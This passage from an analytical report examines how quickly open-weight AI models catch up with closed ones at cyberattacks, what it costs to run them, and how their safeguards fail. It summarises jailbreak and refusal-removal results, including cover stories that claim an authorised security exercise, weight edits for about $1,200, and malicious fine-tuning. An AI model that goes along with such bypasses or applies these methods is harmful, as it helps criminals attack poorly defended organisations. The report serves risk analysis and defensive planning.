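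Memorisation could make the lag look shorter than it is. When Irregular hid new flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model reconstructed the original code from memory in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that the researchers examined, which could help it spot the change. Closed models do this too, but an open-weight model released months after its closed rival has had more time to absorb public code and discussions of known flaws. That may help it on a benchmark made from public software but would not help with a company's private code.

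There is less evidence that the lag is steadily shrinking. AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, but that compares a group of 2025 models with two models from 2026. Epoch's later estimate of six to seven months uses a different method, but it does not suggest any further narrowing. Epoch's estimates of the lag in general ability rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*) to an average of four months the following May (Edwards and Emberson 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). Four to seven months is a reasonable range for planning. The longer figure is safer to use for complicated attacks than for simple ones, but only if being wrong would do little harm.

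### Working out a planning horizon

A defender wants to know how long it is possible to wait before starting to prepare for a new kind of attack. Call this the planning horizon, *H*. It depends on the lag *L*, the time *A* that criminals need to adopt a new open-weight model, the time *E* that has already elapsed since a closed model first showed the ability, and the time *P* that defenders need to patch their systems:

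*H* = *L* + *A* − *E* − *P*.

If *H* is three months, defenders can wait three months before starting and still finish in time. If *H* is negative, they should have started already.

There are good estimates of the lag, but not of how long criminals take to adopt a model after its weights come out. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, as saying that a ransomware crew changes tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The operator of JadePuffer, the AI-driven ransomware attack, returned with much better software after about three weeks. But these are examples of quick attackers, and many criminals were still using commercial models over the summer. Adoption could plausibly take from a week to three months, or longer for criminals who lack the hardware.

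Patching time varies even more. A browser can update itself within days of a release, while JadePuffer's first victim had left a patch uninstalled for over a year. The table assumes one month for a well-run organisation and three months for a slower one. The bad case combines a short lag, adoption within a week and slow patching. The good case combines a seven-month lag, adoption after three months and fast patching.

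| Ability | Time elapsed by 5 December 2026 | *H* in the bad case | *H* in the good case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that a closed model shows for the first time today | None | About 1 month | 9 months |
| Mythos 5's ability to build exploits | About 6 months | Nearly −3 months | 3 months |
| Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits | About 8 months | Nearly −6 months | −1 month |

For a new ability, the bad case uses a lag of four months. The second row uses six months because GLM-5.3 fell well short of Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, and the lag for that ability is already at least that long if no other open-weight model has caught up since. The third row uses five months in both cases because GLM-5.3 has roughly matched Mythos Preview.

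Even on favourable assumptions, defenders have no time left to prepare for downloadable models with Mythos Preview's abilities. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before ordinary users receive the update. In an Epoch test, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for Firefox. For six releases, the model worked out what the fix was for and built an exploit that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

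After that point, a deadline in months is not much use. Each new fix has to reach users before attackers can study it and exploit the flaw, so the software maker can help most by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

The formula also assumes that criminals wait for an open-weight model. Some will jailbreak a closed one or use a stolen account, so the horizon is better treated as the latest safe date to start. For a state that can steal or train a frontier model, the open-weight lag may not apply.

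Lawfare concludes more broadly that efforts to keep dangerous models away from criminals cannot succeed, and that governments should put their effort into better security. The lag supports part of this, because restrictions on closed models cannot keep an ability scarce for long if open-weight models keep catching up within months. But a few months still help, because GLM-5.3's users cannot exploit, on updated systems, any flaw that Project Glasswing's partners fixed in that time.

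### Do unreleased models make the gap longer?

One objection to these figures is that they understate the lag, because closed laboratories have stronger models than they release. If a laboratory finishes a model three months before announcing it, and an open-weight model matches it five months after the announcement, the published lag is five months but the actual lag is eight.

The objection is correct about the distance, which matters when comparing criminals with a laboratory's own staff, a government that gets early access, or a thief who has broken into the laboratory's servers. Some published figures already account for part of this distance, since CAISI's comparisons include the restricted Mythos Preview, but they cannot include models that no outside tester has seen.

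The hidden months do not change the planning horizon, however. Counting from the day the laboratory finished the model adds three months to both the lag and the time elapsed, so the open-weight model arrives on the same date either way. Defenders gain from the hidden period only if they can use the model during it, or if the laboratory at least warns them what is coming.

Keeping a model private for longer may still delay an open-weight copy, because a developer that relies on distillation needs access to the model it copies. Nobody knows how long that delay would be.

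Open-weight developers also hold models back, though usually for less time. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the hosted version, and Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3.

### When a weaker model is the better tool

A more serious objection is that the lag reflects what models can do at their best, while a criminal cares about what a model will actually do when asked. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that most cybercrime isn't limited by any one difficult task, and that a private assistant able to help with many ordinary tasks would change it. Saxe imagines criminals managing teams of AI agents that break into networks, stay there and spread, with people checking on them occasionally. On this view, GLM-5.2 was already good enough in June, and the months it lagged behind Mythos hardly mattered.

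On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 finished the attack in one run out of ten, and the best closed model, with its system-level safeguards off, finished it in seven out of ten. By this rough comparison, a criminal would do better with the closed model only if they could get past those safeguards for the whole attack in more than one run in seven. That might be easy with a good jailbreak, but Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 suggest it might be impossible without one.

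The estimate is very uncertain, because one success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Still, someone with a private copy of the model can keep trying without worrying about a ban. At a 10 percent chance per run, ten runs give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Failed runs against a real company might raise an alarm, but the criminal can move on to another victim.

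More attempts help only with tasks that the model can sometimes do. Kimi K3 never achieved code execution on ExploitBench, so in July a criminal who needed a new browser exploit still had a strong reason to try to use a closed model. A month later, GLM-5.3 had removed much of that reason, and Z.ai released it with safeguards that simple techniques can bypass.

The observed behavior of criminals does not clearly support Saxe. Hackers still preferred Claude and ChatGPT in July, and many criminal jobs, such as writing a convincing email or fixing a script, look harmless enough for a closed model to help with. But the observations date from before GLM-5.3 and probably miss much private use.

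Private use also helps defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos called this overstated because attackers adapt faster. Both could be right about different victims, since a technology company can start using a new model for defence within hours, while a hospital with two IT staff probably cannot.

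Saxe's objection is therefore strongest for attacks on small, poorly defended networks, where an open-weight model that occasionally succeeds is enough. The time defenders of those networks had to prepare ran out in the summer of 2026. The lag still gives well-defended targets some protection, because a long, stealthy intrusion requires a reliable model, and attackers cannot yet download one as good as the best closed models.

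## How safeguards are lost when weights are public

Someone who downloads an open-weight model also gets its refusal training. With the strongest open-weight models of 2026, rewording a request gets past many refusals, and anyone with a modest budget can remove most of the rest.

### Why removing refusals is cheap

Developers add refusal training after the model has learned from trillions of words of text and code how software works and how it fails. The training changes how the model responds to certain requests but doesn't erase that knowledge, so a model that declines to write an exploit can often still write one. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refuses nearly all advanced attack requests, while the version that OpenAI trained further carries out nearly all of them.

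Anyone who holds a model's weights can modify them to weaken its refusals. The change can be small because refusal is a fairly general behavior, and a model declines requests about malware and explosives in much the same way. Making the change doesn't require reteaching the model to program or having the developer's training data. Customers who use a closed-weight model through its ordinary interface can't do this because they can only send text.

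Anthropic removed the refusals from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to measure the effort required. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that this took about 2,200 hours of processor time, or roughly $4,400. The original model refused more than 90 percent of clearly harmful requests, while the altered model refused between 2 and 12 percent and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need only about 600 hours, or $1,200.

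For comparison, DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, which is similar in size, cost about $5.6 million. Anthropic's $4,400 is less than a thousandth of that, and $1,200 is about 1/4,700. GLM-5.3 is newer than V3 and probably cost more to train, which would make these fractions even smaller.

The $1,200 cost for an experienced team is slightly more than the $1,000 RAND assumes an amateur attacker can spend on a whole operation, and well within the budget it assumes for a professional working alone. Most attackers don't need to pay it, because modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release, according to Vonk. An amateur who downloads one has to trust a stranger's work, but doesn't need to know how to train models.

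The developer can't repair these safeguards afterwards, since a better-defended release of GLM would leave the old copies unchanged. Companies that host an open-weight model for others can still put their own filters around it. The Next Web reports that Mistral has published a small model for this purpose, called Shieldstral, which screens text and images against rules written in plain language. It may stop a criminal who rents access from a careful host, but one who runs a private copy won't install it.

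### What unmodified models refuse

An attacker may not need to alter the weights. In its July tests, AISI found that safeguards barely hindered the open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly when it involved reverse engineering a program, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times, without any special jailbreak.

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried to break the same model's safeguards. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks and terrorism.

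Two evaluations of GLM-5.2 appear to conflict. According to The Next Web, the safety organisation SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

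The wording of the requests probably explains the difference. CAISI wrote each of its 30 requests to state a malicious or unauthorised purpose. When it gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, which state no such purpose, the model never refused, even though each task could run to 300 turns. GLM-5.2 therefore seems to have learned to refuse requests that state such a purpose, which a real criminal can leave out.

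CAISI also warns that its results are a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2, because it tried only different prompts and did not edit the weights. The moderate resistance to jailbreaks it found matters much less for someone with their own copy of the model than for someone using a hosted service.

SaferAI's comparison shows that an attacker has to work for Opus 4.7's help but can get GLM-5.2's by asking. It doesn't prove that Claude is secure. State hackers and extortionists have both got Claude to help them by claiming to be security testers, and the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

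### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 matters more because it is much better at building exploits. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported in September that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated attacks, and that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models.

That range covers three techniques, and Anthropic tried each one 50 times per variant. Telling GLM-5.3 that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise worked 64 percent of the time. A manipulation that requires control of the software running the model worked 92 percent of the time, and the version with edited weights complied every time.

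Even at the lowest success rate, 64 percent, the model's refusals offer little protection. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 95 percent of the time, and someone running a private copy can't be banned for trying. The attempts may not be fully independent, since a model that rejects a story once may be more likely to reject it again, but the attacker can also change the story.

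Claude refused when Anthropic tried the cover story on it. The other two techniques can't be used through Claude's interface, so their results don't show whether Anthropic trains its models to refuse better than Z.ai does. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, the same kind of editing would presumably work on them. The 92 and 100 percent figures measure the effect of publishing the weights. Only the 64 percent figure, for the cover story, is much evidence about the quality of Z.ai's training, and Claude's filters may have helped it refuse in that test.

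Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 is a cheap alternative to Claude. Vonk points out that Anthropic's study ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, and thinks this can be "genuine concern and convenient at the same time". That seems right, but the weights are public, so anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. Several organisations without a rival product also found much the same in GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

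CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 twelve days before Anthropic's. It called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 100 percent for the best American result, and 9.4 percent on ExploitGym, another exploit benchmark, compared with 44.4 percent.

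This sounds less alarming than Anthropic's account, in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The results differ partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial progress. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, while CAISI compared it with the best model available in September, and an open-weight model can be close to the first but well behind the second. CAISI's figures support Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 is dangerous enough for its safeguards to matter, but they don't show how easily those safeguards can be removed.

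### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai used the two weeks between announcing GLM-5.3 and publishing the weights to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. According to Baptista and Chen, it also said that only verified users would get the model's most sensitive cyber functions, through a trusted access programme.

The two-week delay could have given security partners with early access time to look for flaws in their own software before attackers had the model, although even a well-run organisation might need twice that long to patch its systems. Z.ai could also have used the time to train the model to refuse more requests, but any refusals it added were as easy to remove as the older ones. This is why Anthropic could describe the model as released without meaningful safeguards even after Z.ai had spent two weeks on them.

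A more basic problem with the trusted access programme is that it can only restrict what people do on Z.ai's own service. Once the weights are public, every copy includes the sensitive functions unless Z.ai removed them first, and nothing suggests that it did. Z.ai's restriction could last two weeks at most, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can keep such a restriction in place indefinitely.

The delay didn't cover the whole model family either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had already published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's weights were still due. In Anthropic's later tests, Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention.

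### Removing the ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 24 October, worse at hacking. Before training, it removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the practice environments in which the model learns by trial and error, but kept material on general programming. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal benchmark, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A similar build without the filtering scored 90.5 percent, and the earlier Kimi K3 scored 33.3 percent.

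Filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19.0 percent. Describing this as a 9.5-point drop from a 90.5 percent success rate can make the effect look small, because percentages are misleading near the top of a scale, where there is little room left to improve. Odds treat both ends of the scale alike, so the last column of the table converts them to points on CAISI's scale (400 for each tenfold increase in the odds), assuming that all the tasks are equally hard.

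| Version | Score | Failure rate | Odds of success | Points above Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered | 81.0% | 19.0% | 4.26 | About 370 |
| Similar build, unfiltered | 90.5% | 9.5% | 9.53 | About 510 |

The unfiltered build gained about 510 points on Kimi K3, and filtering removed about 140 of them, or 27 percent. Measured in percentage points, filtering removed 17 percent of the gain. Moonshot launched the two models 100 days apart, so at the company's recent pace, filtering removed the equivalent of two and a half to four weeks of progress in hacking ability.

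For an attacker, the filtered model is still a large upgrade on the Kimi model that was already free to download. Much of hacking is ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why a program fails, and Moonshot deliberately kept those skills. Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 also suggests that related skills are hard to separate. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai wanted GLM-5.3 to get better at finding flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them rose much further than intended.

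Filtering may have a bigger effect on the hardest tasks than the average suggests. If most of Moonshot's benchmark consists of work that a good programmer could do, filtering might barely change the average while removing the specialised knowledge needed for, say, a browser exploit. Moonshot's figures don't show whether this happened, and they can't be compared with GLM-5.3's scores on public tests because Moonshot used its own benchmark.

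Moonshot said its goal was not to release weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability. That frontier includes closed models such as Mythos, so Moonshot could meet this goal and still publish a model much better at hacking than any existing open-weight model. It may also have had legal reasons for caution. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find flaws, although it is unclear how such rules would apply to weights that anyone in the world can download.

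### Whether someone could put the ability back

Removing an ability should be harder to undo than refusal training, because the attacker has to restore the missing knowledge. That requires flawed programs to train the model on, a way to check whether an attack worked, and much more computing power than Anthropic used on GLM-5.3's refusals.

A strong developer could clearly restore an ability that had been removed from a model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, without training from scratch or changing the model's structure. This more than doubled the ExploitBench score. The work required so many practice environments that Z.ai had AI agents build some of them. A leading state could do similar work with its own secret exploits, though a ransomware gang would find it much harder. But if even one capable group restored the ability and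 published the result, the gang could download it.

An attacker might also recover some of the missing knowledge without any training by letting the model consult documents while it works, as the operators in Changsha did with Claude.

All of this is inference. Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, but a month after that date there appears to be no public test of how much training it takes to restore what the filtering removed. The unfiltered build's 90.5 percent roughly indicates what a successful attempt might reach, though someone who trained the model specifically to hack could go higher.

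### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had faced the same question in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI reasoned that a developer who publishes weights also releases every version that others can make from them. They therefore tried to make the most dangerous version themselves, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

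For cyber risk, OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to solve hacking puzzles with the ability to write and run code. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing. The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below the "High" level of risk in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it was possibly slightly more capable in biology but otherwise offered little advance. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

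The argument is strong when the result is that low, because it hardly matters that anyone can remove the model's refusals if the altered model isn't very dangerous. OpenAI also has more computing power and better training methods than any criminal, so the test should overstate what a criminal could do with gpt-oss at the time. The test is less reassuring about states, or about later years, when fine-tuning methods and the software that runs AI agents will have improved and the weights will still be available.

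The same reasoning gives a very different answer for GLM-5.3, which approaches Mythos Preview at building exploits without any malicious fine-tuning. Z.ai published cyber scores for GLM-5.3 and tested it with security partners, but does not appear to have published a test of an altered version. It published no cyber or safeguard results for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI, and no safety framework. Moonshot came closer to testing an altered version by reporting the score of its unfiltered build, which users might try to recreate.

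As a result, the best public evidence on an altered GLM-5.3 comes from a competitor, Anthropic, which published it a month after the weights came out. Government testing before release might fill the gap, but The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models so far doesn't cover open-weight ones.

### The defenders' case for open weights

Defenders have good reasons to want open-weight models, though some of the properties they value also make the models hard to control. According to AISI, an organisation can run such a model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it because no provider can alter or withdraw it. Researchers also need weights for some kinds of safety work, including AISI's own.

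Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, and this became a stronger selling point in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A team using GLM-5.2 did not face that risk. Weak refusals can also help defenders, since testing a company's own network often involves the same requests a criminal would make. SaferAI couldn't complete its evaluation of Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing.

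Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is plausible for a hospital or a small utility with an engineer who has time to do it. Many have no such engineer, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw they leave unpatched.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI answers that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Trusted access programmes make this position easier to defend than it was a year ago, because individual defenders can now apply for Mythos and expect a decision within days. The programmes are less useful to people who can't send confidential code to an American company, or who live in a country Anthropic doesn't serve. For them, the realistic alternative to an open-weight model may be a much weaker model.

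By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models, as reported in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). It is some evidence, but a month is short, and some criminals may take three months or more to adopt a new model. Investigators also usually can't tell which model an attacker ran in private, as Sysdig found with JadePuffer. A sharp rise in serious attacks would be noticeable even if nobody could identify the model used, so figures on attacks overall would test Lambert's argument better than a search for attacks attributed to GLM-5.3.

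## What it costs to run a downloadable model

Anyone can download a copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, but running it requires chips with enough memory to hold it. The largest open-weight models of 2026 need hardware that rents for about $2,000 a day. An attacker can avoid most of that cost by paying a hosting company for each token, but the company then receives every request.

### Memory for the weights

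A byte is eight bits, so the memory that a model's weights take up is

bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (also called parameters). At about four bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes (TB), but the download is 1.56 TB. Part of the difference comes from K3's number format, which adds a shared exponent to each block of weights, according to the cloud company Hyperstack. Normally 32 weights share eight extra bits, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 TB. The rest of the difference probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stored more precisely.

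Large models run on servers that usually hold eight graphics processors. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory (141 GB per chip), and one with eight B300 chips has 2,304 GB (288 GB per chip). The table compares the sizes of four open-weight models with the memory of these servers. The sizes of the two GLM models come from MindStudio and Doubleword's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, and the size of Google's Gemma 4 comes from GMI Cloud.

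| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Eight 141 GB chips | Eight 288 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | About 4 | 1,400 GB by the formula, 1,560 GB in practice | Too small | 744 GB left over |
| GLM-5.3 | 743 billion | 8 | 743 GB | 385 GB left over | 1,561 GB left over |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 8 | 320 GB | 808 GB left over | 1,984 GB left over |
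| Gemma 4 26B | 26 billion | 4 | 13 GB by the formula, about 14 GB in practice | Fits on one 16 GB home card | Fits on one 16 GB home card |

K3 divides many of its weights into 896 groups called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion weights are active at a time, according to the hosting company Featherless. This greatly reduces the computation required but not the memory, because the next token may need different experts. Someone without enough graphics memory can keep some experts in a computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

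Published hardware requirements for K3 vary because they assume different chips and numbers of users. Eight 192 GB chips have 1,536 GB of memory, slightly less than the weights need, so Yotta Labs (2026) recommends about 2 TB spread over several servers. The setup guide *Kimi K3* from vLLM, a widely used program for running models, gives a minimum of eight GB300 chips, which have about as much memory as B300s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production use, according to Northflank. That suits a company with many customers, but a criminal running a few agents could manage with the minimum.

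### Memory for long contexts

A model also needs memory for its context, the text it is working with. The software saves intermediate results for every token in the context so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. When an agent attacks a network, its context fills up with source code, command output and notes on what has failed.

Loading a model may leave little memory for context. A Hugging Face user reported running K3 on 16 H200 chips in two servers. The weights took up 102.75 GB of each chip's 141 GB, and other overheads left about 8 GB per chip for context. That was enough for 308,608 tokens, shared among all simultaneous conversations. At the same rate, one conversation at K3's limit of about a million tokens would need 27 GB per chip.

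This setup generated 16.8 tokens per second for a single request and about 147 in total for 54 simultaneous requests. But 54 agents sharing its memory would have only about 5,700 tokens of context each, too little for a long attack. Three agents with 100,000 tokens each would nearly fill the memory. In the user's test, four simultaneous requests got a combined 30 tokens per second, so an attacker running a few long-running agents would get closer to 30 than to 147.

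### Renting the chips

The rents in the next table come from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which collected them from two marketplaces, RunPod and Vast.ai, on 14 November 2026.

| Hardware | Model it can hold | Cheapest rent per hour | Typical rent per hour | Typical rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H200 chips | Kimi K3 | $32 | $74 | $1,770 |
| 8 B300 chips | Kimi K3 | $56 | $85 | $2,040 |
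| 8 H200 chips | GLM-5.3 at 8 bits | $16 | $37 | $885 |
| 4 H200 chips | GLM-5.3-Flash at 8 bits | $8 | $18 | $442 |
| 1 RTX 3090 home card | Gemma 4 26B at 4 bits | $0.10 | $0.20 | $4.70 |

These totals are the price of a single chip multiplied by the number of chips, so they may be too low for K3, which needs chips with fast connections between them. Rents also change quickly. Two weeks later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) listed the H200 at $6.88 an hour, up nearly 15 percent in a week, and the B300 at $10.85. At those prices, 16 H200s would cost $110 an hour and eight B300s would cost $87.

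RAND's amateur, with $1,000 for a whole operation, could rent the B300 server for less than 12 hours. Downloading K3's 1.56 TB over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about three and a half of those hours and cost nearly $300 in rent. Loading the weights and starting the software took the Hugging Face user another 13 minutes. RAND's OC2 professional, with $10,000, could rent the server for almost five days.

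Buying a server makes sense only for someone who will use it heavily. Suppose, for illustration, that a server with eight B300 chips costs $500,000. Renting the same chips costs about $62,000 a month, so the purchase would pay for itself after eight months of constant use, or after 32 months if the chips were busy a quarter of the time. Electricity and cooling would lengthen both periods somewhat. A hosting company cannot cut off someone who owns the server, but the police can seize the machine and any data stored on it.

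### Paying by the token

The alternative is to pay a company that already runs the model and shares its servers among many customers. In July, AISI compared what its cyber tests would cost at the developers' advertised prices. The prices per task in the table cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so they can be compared only within a pair.

| Pair | Model | 100-million-token range run | Each task that both models solved |
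|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| 1 | GLM-5.2 | About $46 | $6.12 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) also reports that GLM-5.2 costs about half as much to run as its American rivals. DeepSeek V4-Pro is far cheaper still. It was 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per range run but only 45 times cheaper per solved task, possibly because it used more tokens to reach the same answer. A low price per token also doesn't help with tasks that the cheaper model can't do.

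Opus's $85 for 100 million tokens works out to 85 cents per million, while Anthropic charges $40 per million for the output of Fable 5.2. Fable is the more expensive model, but that alone doesn't explain such a large difference. Most of the 100 million tokens were probably repeated text, because an agent resends most of its earlier context at every step. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed.

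These prices are for the developers' own services. AISI didn't use those services for the open-weight models, so it warns that real computing costs may differ. A criminal who pays DeepSeek $1.19 gets the unmodified model and leaves DeepSeek a record of the attack. Other hosts set their own prices and rules. A criminal who wants to use a copy with its refusals edited out normally has to find a host that offers one or rent the chips to run it.

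The eight-hour run in which GLM-5.3-Flash built a Chrome exploit for Anthropic would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Vonk. In Epoch AI's test, each Firefox exploit that the full GLM-5.3 built cost about fifty times as much, though the model first had to work out the flaw from a newly published fix. The $20.40 doesn't include the researcher's 20 minutes of attention or the training that made those 20 minutes enough.

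### When self-hosting becomes cheaper

A rented server costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while a hosting company charges per token. If a server costs *R* dollars an hour and a hosting company charges *p* dollars per million tokens, renting is cheaper when the user processes more than *R* / *p* million tokens an hour.

GLM-5.2 is the same size as GLM-5.3, so it fits on eight H200s, which together typically cost $37 an hour to rent. AISI's $46 run cost $0.46 per million tokens. At that price, renting the server breaks even at about 80 million tokens an hour, or 19 full range runs a day. The figure falls to 8 runs a day with the cheapest H200 listing and rises to 29 with EconoTimes' higher rental price. A server might handle this volume because most of the tokens are repeated context, which it can keep in memory. But a criminal would need enough work to keep many agents busy day and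 night.

The same calculation for DeepSeek V4-Pro gives 31 runs an hour, even if it fits on the same $37 server. That is about 860,000 tokens per second, far more than one server is likely to handle. Saving money is therefore not a reason to host V4-Pro privately while DeepSeek charges so little.

For the Chrome exploit, renting four H200s for the eight hours would typically cost $147, compared with Z.ai's charge of $20.40. An attacker would have to run at least eight such jobs at once on the rented chips to save money.

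K3 is even harder to run cheaply on a small scale. At the full measured speed of 147 tokens per second, the setup with 16 H200s generated about 530,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of $139 per million at typical rents. With four requests at a time, the cost rises to about $680 per million. Fable 5.2, the strongest public model, costs $40 per million output tokens, although its customers also pay for input. The H200 is an older chip that handles K3's number format inefficiently, and the user expected newer chips to be substantially faster. Even so, a B300 server at $85 an hour would have to generate about 590 tokens per second continuously to match Fable's output price.

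For most criminals, self-hosting offers privacy and freedom from refusals but usually costs more than a hosted model. The extra cost is largest for someone who needs only a few runs, because that person pays for a whole server and uses little of its capacity.

### Storing the weights with fewer bits

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by rounding its weights. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, while a four-bit number can take only 16. The software limits the loss of precision by giving each small block of weights its own scale, so that the 16 values cover the range used in that block. At 16 bits, GLM-5.3's weights would take up about 1.5 TB. They take up 743 GB at eight bits and about 372 GB at four bits. The four-bit version would fit on four H200s instead of eight, which would halve the rent.

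Rounding to eight bits usually makes little difference to a model's answers. Rounding to four is riskier, and the loss depends on the model, the rounding method and the task. The answer to a short programming problem may not change, but a task with a long context is more likely to suffer because the model has to pick out details from a large amount of text.

Small losses can also add up over a long attack. A model that completes each step of a 32-step attack 99 percent of the time, and cannot recover from a failure, would finish the attack 72 percent of the time. If rounding cut its success on each step to 98 percent, it would finish only 52 percent of the time. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so this example exaggerates the effect, but a loss of one percentage point on a short coding test could still mean a much larger loss on a long task.

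Developers can avoid much of the damage by training a model with the rounding already in place. Moonshot did this for K3 from an early stage of fine-tuning, according to Featherless, and published the weights at four bits. TechInformed reports that K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. If the tested version used the same format as the published weights, a model stored at four bits can complete a long attack. But there was no 16-bit version for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much the rounding reduced K3's ability.

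The result is also weak evidence of how a model performs after somebody else has compressed it after training. At two bits per weight, K3 would take up about 700 GB and fit on eight H200s, but each weight could have only four values. A criminal using such a copy would have a worse model than the one AISI tested, and might not know how much worse.

### What runs at home

Gemma 4 26B, compressed to four bits, fits on a 16 GB graphics card, the kind many people buy for games. GMI Cloud says the model generates 85 tokens per second on consumer hardware, mainly because only 4 billion of its weights are active for each token. At that speed, it can generate about 7 million tokens a day, enough for 24,000 messages of 300 tokens, for little more than the cost of electricity. A rented RTX 3090 would do the same work for about $5 a day.

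A model of this size is good enough for many routine criminal jobs, such as translating a scam, writing personalised phishing messages or sorting stolen documents. It can also write short scripts and explain error messages. The original WormGPT ran on an old model with only 6 billion weights, so a market already existed for less capable help.

A model small enough to run at home would probably be much worse at carrying out an intrusion by itself. GLM-5.2, which has nearly 30 times as many weights as Gemma 4 26B, got stuck about a third of the way through AISI's network attack. Memory is also limited. Gemma can accept a context of 256,000 tokens, but its weights leave only about 2 GB free on a 16 GB card, which may not be enough for the saved results of a long context. A 24 GB card leaves more room but doesn't make the model more capable. A small model could still be useful if a person plans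 the attack and gives the model one short task at a time.

A model run at home also leaves no records with a provider, so a fraudster who mainly needs text may have no reason to use a larger one. But a model small enough to run at home can't produce a browser exploit.

### Whether cost still limits criminals

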